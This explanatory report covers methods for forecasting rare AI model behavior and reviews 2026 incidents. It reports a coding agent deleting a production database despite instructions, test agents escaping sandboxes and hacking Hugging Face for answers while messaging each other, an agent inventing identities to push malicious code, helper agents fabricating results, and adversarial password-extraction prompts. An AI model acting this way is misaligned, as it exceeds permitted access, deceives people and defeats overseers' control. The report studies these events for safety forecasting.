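Another experiment used the forecasts to pick which of two models would write the more dangerous query on a fixed budget. The picks were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often, so the forecasts' skill was about 20%.

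### When the extrapolation fails

The method assumes that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that the linear trend continues beyond the range tested. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the kind of query changes, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Their largest checks used 500,000 queries, so nobody has tested a forecast for a billion.

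*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can fail even if both sets of queries come from the same distribution. In one experiment, a model must keep a password secret, and about 0.3% of the prompts are attacks optimized against the model by a search algorithm. A test of 44 prompts usually contains none of these attacks, while a larger set of 891 usually contains at least one. A line fitted to the test then describes only the ordinary prompts and gives far too low a forecast. Similarly, the company would learn little from its 1,000 bug reports about how the agent would respond to a report written to manipulate it.

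Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the method on real prompts that the WildChat collection marks as toxic. They forecast the highest probability, across a larger set of these prompts, that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models (270 million to 32 billion parameters), the forecast was too low at some sizes of the larger set. At the worst size for each model, it was too low by a factor of 5 to 246, depending on the model. Larger models weren't consistently easier or harder to forecast.

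These forecasts are a harsh test of the method because they used only 44 test prompts. With 5,000 test prompts, forecasts of four other WildChat scores, including a similar one for offensive words, were too high on average. A likely reason is that some scores have an upper limit, so they level off while the line keeps rising.

Changing the kind of prompt increased the error more. In the password experiment, the forecast was typically off by a factor of about 57 when the test and the larger set had the same mix of prompts, and by a factor of about 5,000 when the test contained only the mildest kind and the larger set contained only the others.

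If a model's behavior on common queries carries little information about its behavior on rare ones, no forecaster can predict the rare behavior from the common queries alone. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model, training it so that a line through its highest test scores correctly predicts its highest scores in a larger set. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a version that changes the model as little as possible reduced it by a factor of 3.2. Earlier attempts on those prompts had left the models answering mostly in asterisks, which made the replies easier to forecast but useless.

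### Estimating small probabilities with fewer samples

All these forecasts require the elicitation probability of each test query, which takes many samples to measure if it is small. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this sampling by calculating the probability of one fixed sentence or word, but a model can give the same harmful information in many other ways.

Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of any harmful answer by importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a steering vector, a fixed change to its internal activity that makes harmful answers more likely. They then sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000 and the unsafe version 1 time in 10. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 50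 will be harmful. If each counts as 1/1,000 of an answer, the estimate is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would probably contain no harmful ones.

This method matched estimates from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's internal parameters, and its accuracy depends on how well another model classifies answers as harmful.

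The estimates also show that one query's probability of getting a harmful answer is a poor guide to a similar query's. Angell and colleagues had Grok 3 reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more likely to get a harmful answer. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B's probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million. For one of the rewordings, it was 28%.

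They then used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the highest probabilities in the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. This was a fairly easy test, because the second set was only about 2.3 times as large as the first and the random split put different wordings of the same request in both sets.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behavior in models that outsiders can only query. They sample prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme answers, generate variations of them and repeat. If each round keeps the most extreme tenth, the prompts left after three rounds represent 0.1³, or one in 1,000, of the original distribution. With as few as 200 queries, they estimated how often models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write extremely long answers. However, the prompts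 were artificial strings of tokens, and the researchers caution that these probabilities don't estimate how common the behavior is in real use.

### PosteriorBench

Importance sampling gives accurate estimates only if the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original. If the unsafe version rarely produces some forms of the behavior, the estimate will usually be too low. To check for this, researchers need many real examples of rare behavior. To collect them for *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, generate 50 million short answers to each of 20 real prompts. They labeled all one billion answers for seven behaviors that a program can recognize, such as swearing or using a Chinese character.

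The benchmark has 21 tasks, and the probability of the behavior ranges from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. For each task, a method has to build a sampler that shows the behavior in at least 10% of its answers. The sampler's examples should resemble the original model's as closely as possible. Xun and colleagues measure the resemblance partly by the extra log loss from using the sampler's probabilities to forecast the original model's real examples.

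No earlier training method clearly beat simple fine-tuning, which means running the model until it has shown the behavior often enough and then training it on those examples. One method did slightly better on one measure at its largest budget, but the difference was smaller than the standard error. Fine-tuning takes many runs for the rarest behaviors, though, since a million runs yield only about ten examples of a behavior with a probability of 1 in 100,000.

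Methods that take less compute, such as writing a system prompt or adding a steering vector, improved little after about 100,000 runs. On one swearing task, the fine-tuned sampler had an extra log loss of 3.1 after 3.7 million runs, compared with 25.1 for a system prompt chosen with 19,000 runs. Steering had an extra log loss of 50, the maximum the scoring allowed, and its sample answer was mostly nonsense.

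Samplers that more closely resembled the original model gave better estimates of the behavior's probability. The poor result for steering is consistent with the estimates by Angell and colleagues, which they checked against direct sampling. Xun and colleagues found that how well steering worked depended more on the type of behavior than on its rarity. So a company that uses importance sampling should check it separately for each behavior, though the rarest behaviors are the hardest to check. The benchmark's model is very small, but the methods that use less compute also did poorly on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters.

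### Forecasting a group of agents

Tests of a single agent can also mislead when several agents respond to each other's decisions. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) studied groups of 12 agents, all running Llama 3.1 8B, that had to escalate or dismiss a security alert. The software repeatedly paired agents at random, and each agent could see what its last five partners had chosen. According to the prompt, an agent would earn points for matching its partner's choice.

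Two of the alerts differed only in whether a minor log record was missing or had arrived late. An agent deciding alone had a 39% probability of dismissing the first and a 34% probability of dismissing the second. In groups, the average probabilities were about 26% and 54%. The naive forecast that a group will decide as one agent does was wrong about both probabilities and about which alert the agents would dismiss more often.

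Magistrali and Shani first tried to forecast the group's behavior by showing a single agent made-up histories of its partners' choices and recording its responses. For the second alert, this method predicted an average dismissal probability of about 0.72, which was 0.18 higher than the group's actual average of 0.54.

Logs of the group's normal operation gave much better forecasts. From these logs, Magistrali and Shani calculated *g*(*d*), the average probability that an agent dismisses the alert when *d* of its last five partners did. They used it to forecast how the group would respond if *k* of its 12 members always dismissed the alert. If the other agents dismiss it with average probability *m*, the chance that any one remembered partner dismissed it is roughly *φ* = (*k* + (12 − *k*)*m*)/12. The forecast is the value of *m* that reproduces itself:

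*m* = Σ C(5, *d*) *φ*ᵈ (1 − *φ*)⁵⁻ᵈ *g*(*d*)

The sum runs over *d* from 0 to 5, and C(5, *d*) is the number of ways to choose *d* of the five partners. Magistrali and Shani recorded their forecasts before the test runs.

| Members that always dismiss | Forecast for the others | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.599 | 0.606 |
| 4 | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| 5 | 0.680 | 0.685 |

The average error was 0.0058. A forecast of no change from normal operation would have missed by about 0.11, so the skill was about 95%. Always guessing 0.65 would have missed by 0.029, and the skill relative to that guess is 80%. However, choosing 0.65 requires knowing roughly where the results will fall. Interpolation from groups with one, three and six such members missed by 0.016 to 0.021. Magistrali and Shani had seen the results for those groups before they chose their type of model, although they calibrated it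 only on normal operation.

The tiny errors were partly luck. In a later set of runs, groups with four such members averaged 0.633 instead of 0.658, a bigger difference than any error in the table. When Magistrali and Shani applied the same response curve to groups of 12, 24 and 48 agents, every forecast was too high, though by no more than 0.033.

The formula uses only the number of dismissals, not the reasons agents give for them. In another scenario, a rule forbade dismissal, but six members always dismissed the alert and gave a persuasive reason. The forecast dismissal rate for the others was about 1%, and the measured rate was 4.9%. The study also covers only one small model and one task, in which the prompt rewarded agreement. Magistrali and Shani also tried Qwen, Gemma and Phi models, but those models' choices were too one-sided to test the method.

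## What experts expected, and what deployed agents did

Magistrali and Shani could forecast their groups of agents because they had logs of how the groups normally behaved. People who work with AI agents also form expectations without such measurements, and a few have written theirs down before seeing the result.

### Twelve forecasts of an AI researcher

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to detect that a model for tabular data has become less accurate because its inputs have changed. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question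 for six days, with $3,000 to spend on model calls and a separate budget for processors. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results from 1 to 6, as conference reviewers would.

Before sharing any results, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation or policy what they expected. The twelve knew the agents' setup but not the research questions. Their median probability that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept was 30%. Two put it at 10% or less, and one at 95%. The reviewers gave one paper a 2 ("reject") and the other a 1 ("strong reject").

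The median forecast of 30% had a Brier score of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, which gives it a skill of 64%. The individual respondents did worse on average. Their answers were published in ranges, so their average Brier score could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.23, and the person who answered 95% accounts for a third to a half of it. Someone who assumed that the agents would fail would have had a perfect score.

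The respondents also gave a median probability of 60% that the agents would reach a more moderate standard. An agent could meet it by answering its question in a way that was novel and defensible, or that impressed the reviewer, even if the paper wasn't acceptable. The reviewers liked the literature reviews and found a few minor results interesting, but neither agent really answered its question. The median forecast has a Brier score of 0.16 if that counts as reaching the standard, and 0.36 if it doesn't, which would be worse than guessing 50%.

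The respondents predicted the reasons for failure fairly well. Seven of the twelve expected a lack of creativity and judgment to be the main cause, and ten expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. Both agents began with reasonable hypotheses and dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of rethinking the research. How well the forecasts match the results depends partly on how the failures are described, though, since some of the coauthors blame faulty reasoning instead of a lack of creativity.

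### Which misconduct they expected

The survey also listed six things that might go wrong during at least one of the runs. Eleven people answered this part.

| Event | Expected by | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loop of errors the agent can't resolve | 9 of 11 | No, except for one bug that a person had to patch |
| Selective testing or reporting of results | 7 of 11 | No significant case found |
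| Obvious formatting mistakes | 7 of 11 | Yes, both papers were over the page limit |
| Made-up results | 6 of 11 | Five cases of made-up or misrepresented results by helper agents, all caught by the main agent |
| Lying about an experiment or misreporting it | 4 of 11 | Possibly, in the same five cases |
| A catastrophic action | 2 of 11 | None reported, though one agent saved an access token in its code repository |

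Most respondents expected the agents to make weak results look strong. The agents mostly did the opposite, starting with claims that would have been easy to sell and giving them up for negative findings. (One reviewer still thought that the results reflected choices made after the fact.)

For a rough score, we can treat the share of respondents who expected an event as the group's probability for it. On the four events with the clearest outcomes (error loops, selective reporting, formatting mistakes and catastrophic actions), the group's Brier score is 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. But this result depends heavily on how we count a software bug that repeatedly crashed the agents' sessions until the researchers patched it. Kirgis and colleagues consider the respondents too pessimistic about errors, because the agents solved every other technical problem themselves.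 If we counted the bug as an unresolvable error, the group's Brier score would fall to 0.15 and its skill would be 40%.

Twelve people are too few to show how well experts forecast in general. Even if the eleven who answered the question about error loops had been a random sample of experts, the share of all experts who expected such loops could be anywhere from 48% to 98%. Nearly all of them were coauthors of the study, and two also helped review one of the agents' papers. The study also had only two main runs. A later run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same way, so the poor results were probably not specific to one model. The survey does show that well-informed people can disagree about an agent's chances by 85 percentage points or more, and that most of them can correctly expect it to fail but be wrong about what misconduct will occur.

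### Forecasts on a public platform

There are few other recorded forecasts of what particular agents would do. The survey that preceded the first paper on emergent misalignment has no published numbers. The forecasting site Metaculus has some relevant questions, but they are about AI systems in general, not a named agent in a given situation.

In December 2024, Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) asked whether anyone would report such access to another computer system before the end of the year. The 29 forecasters gave it 5%, and it didn't happen. Metaculus gave them a baseline score of 93, where 100 is perfect and a forecast of 50% earns 0. That is equivalent to a skill of 93% under log loss. A high score was easy to get because the question had only three weeks to run. Someone who gave it 1% because little happens in any three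 weeks would have scored nearly 99.

A question without a deadline was harder to forecast. Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) asked when an AI would get into systems outside its designated environment. In July 2025, the median forecast from 14 people was July 2028. By November, two more people had joined and the median had moved to November 2028, with a 25% chance that it would happen before April 8, 2027.

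It seems to have happened in April 2026, the date Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives for the earliest of several cases involving its own models. If these cases count, the forecasters expected the event too late and were moving their forecasts in the wrong direction. They gave it a 25% chance of happening before April 8, 2027, so their log loss was 1.39, twice that of a 50% forecast. A single early event doesn't prove that they were badly calibrated, because events given a 25% chance should happen one time in four. They were also nearly certain that it would happen eventually. In October 2024, forecasters on Metaculus had put the probability of a reported case before 2033 at 95%.

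### Three incidents of 2026

In April 2026, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, asked a coding agent why a test version of his website didn't match the public one. The agent deleted the company's production database, although he had told it not to do anything destructive (Ruwitch interviewed him in *Recent AI 'escapes' are a warning*). The company that hosted the database recovered the data. In that company's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

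In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models had reduced safeguards and were not supposed to have internet access. They got online anyway and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on July 21. Its longer account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release.

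A week after the first disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that an agent in one of its own hacking tests had been targeting real people. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had invented several identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI's *Incident Report* found no resulting harm.

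Only the PocketOS agent was in ordinary use. The other two incidents happened during tests, with some of the usual protections switched off.

### General warnings and specific acts

People had warned about each kind of behavior beforehand, but a forecast of the incident itself would have needed much more detail.

| Incident | Warning that already existed | What happened, to whom and when |
| --- | --- | --- |
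| PocketOS | An agent may take destructive steps that nobody asked for | Deletion of PocketOS's production database during a routine repair, April 2026 |
| OpenAI | A model may cheat on a task by forbidden means | Break-in at Hugging Face to find test answers, July 2026 |
| AISI | An agent may deceive people if this helps with its task | Invented identities to win over one project's maintainer, late July 2026 |

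The warnings in the middle column were common, but nobody appears to have published a forecast of any of the acts in the last column. The founder of PocketOS had thought of the danger, since his instructions ruled out destructive actions. OpenAI points to a boat-racing game from about a decade ago, in which an agent learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. According to CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*, the security specialist Katie Moussouris and others in her industry had already suspected that AI models were capable of unauthorized hacking, which is less specific than a forecast that a particular model would do it.

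We shouldn't expect anyone to have forecast the exact incident. Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure at the start of 2026 that some AI agent would break into another organization's systems that year. If she considered all twelve months, five developers and a hundred possible victims equally likely, she would have assigned a probability of 0.9 ÷ (12 × 5 × 100), or 0.015%, to the first break-in being by an OpenAI model at Hugging Face in July. We would therefore learn little about her ability from her failure to name the incident.

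A forecast between these two extremes could have been useful, such as one that agents in a certain test would reach the internet, and OpenAI had good evidence for that. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and getting online without permission. After an outage in early July, OpenAI's security staff closed some of the routes the agents had used, but the people in charge of that response didn't know how significant the earlier behavior was. Within days, the agents were online again. Someone who knew what the team saw in May and forecast more of the same would have been right about the internet access, though not about Hugging Face.

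Outsiders couldn't have made that forecast because OpenAI hadn't published the evidence. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused another unreleased model that escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, but described that case only a day before it disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

Part of the problem at AISI was a forecast of no change. AISI had given its agents internet access because it considered the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it didn't revisit this judgment quickly enough as models became more capable. It also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because this hadn't seemed necessary. The unsanctioned actions took place from July 25 to 28, after OpenAI's first disclosure, but AISI says it "did not anticipate" their extent and severity.

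Sometimes the developer doesn't know what situation it should be forecasting. Anthropic describes three cases in which Claude models entered the systems of real organizations during hacking exercises. The prompts said there was no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew this was false. A perfect forecast of Claude's behavior in a sealed environment would have missed all three intrusions. The models also reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on, Mythos 5 persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped. Anthropic thinks this may reflect progress but warns against drawing conclusions from three cases.

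Experts disagree about how surprising such incidents are. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, whom Ruwitch interviewed, considers these systems ultimately unpredictable. The two views are compatible if Mitchell means that we can predict the kind of behavior and Russell means that we can't predict the particular act. The results were also hard to foresee. Under Vingean uncertainty, we at least expect a capable agent to achieve its goal, but OpenAI's agents didn't improve their test scores by breaking into Hugging Face, and AISI's agent never got its code accepted.

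### Incidents without a rate

The PocketOS incident shows that a coding agent can delete a database, but not how often this happens, because people don't publicize the jobs in which an agent leaves the database alone. Ten reported deletions in a year would mean a rate of one in a million if agents did ten million jobs that year, and one in a billion if they did ten billion. A forecaster who knew only about the ten reports couldn't tell which rate was right.

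Two of the organizations published the number of runs they examined. Anthropic found unauthorized access in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found actions outside the scope of its test in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12, a rate roughly 1,900 times as high. Most of this difference probably comes from the tests and from what each organization counted. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and counted any action beyond the test's scope, while Anthropic counted only runs in which Claude got into real systems. Some of AISI's agents also used accounts that earlier agents had left behind, so the runs weren't independent.

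The model also mattered. At AISI, 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 contained unsanctioned actions, compared with 1 of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. None of these figures measures how often agents take such actions in ordinary use. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure in the test that led to the Hugging Face incident, and found that the usual ChatGPT software and instructions could lower the rate more than a hundredfold.

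Incident reports can also make misbehavior look rarer than it is. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had been able to reach hadn't noticed anything, and Anthropic found the cases only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search. In a report that Willison (2026) quotes, Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies during tests months earlier, in May. The wave of disclosures that began in July doesn't show that agents started to misbehave that month, because some of the acts were older and more people were looking for them.

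### Hindsight

Once we know what happened, we easily find the warnings that fit it and forget the ones that didn't come true. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* claims foresight in its title. It identifies one general pattern, a model pursuing a narrow goal too far, in OpenAI's description of the incident. To judge such foresight, we would need a list of everything people had warned about, with dates and probabilities, including the dangers that never appeared.

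Retrospective tests of safety systems have a similar problem. OpenAI reports that its current monitor, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitoring of this kind of behavior, so the test can't show how well the monitor would have done without that knowledge. It also can't show how many false alarms the monitor would raise on ordinary runs.

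The agent's own explanation isn't reliable either. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane treats the PocketOS agent's reply to his questions as a confession. But the agent wrote it after the deletion, when the rule it had broken was obvious, and models' explanations can be misleading even for simple questions.

Patterns found in hindsight can still be tested on the next case. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) in the hacking test, but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their unauthorized messages. AISI also suspects that nearly impossible tasks push agents towards forbidden methods, although some of its agents broke the rules even when they could have solved the task properly. Before its next test, a developer could forecast how much more often agents will break the rules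 on tasks that no model has solved, and then count the violations.

Most experts' public forecasts since the incidents are less precise. Moussouris told CBS News that she expects "a lot more hacks and unauthorized actions" before anyone finds a solution. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organization Apollo Research, also expects such behavior to become more common. Neither gave a number or a date, so almost any further incident will seem to confirm their forecasts.
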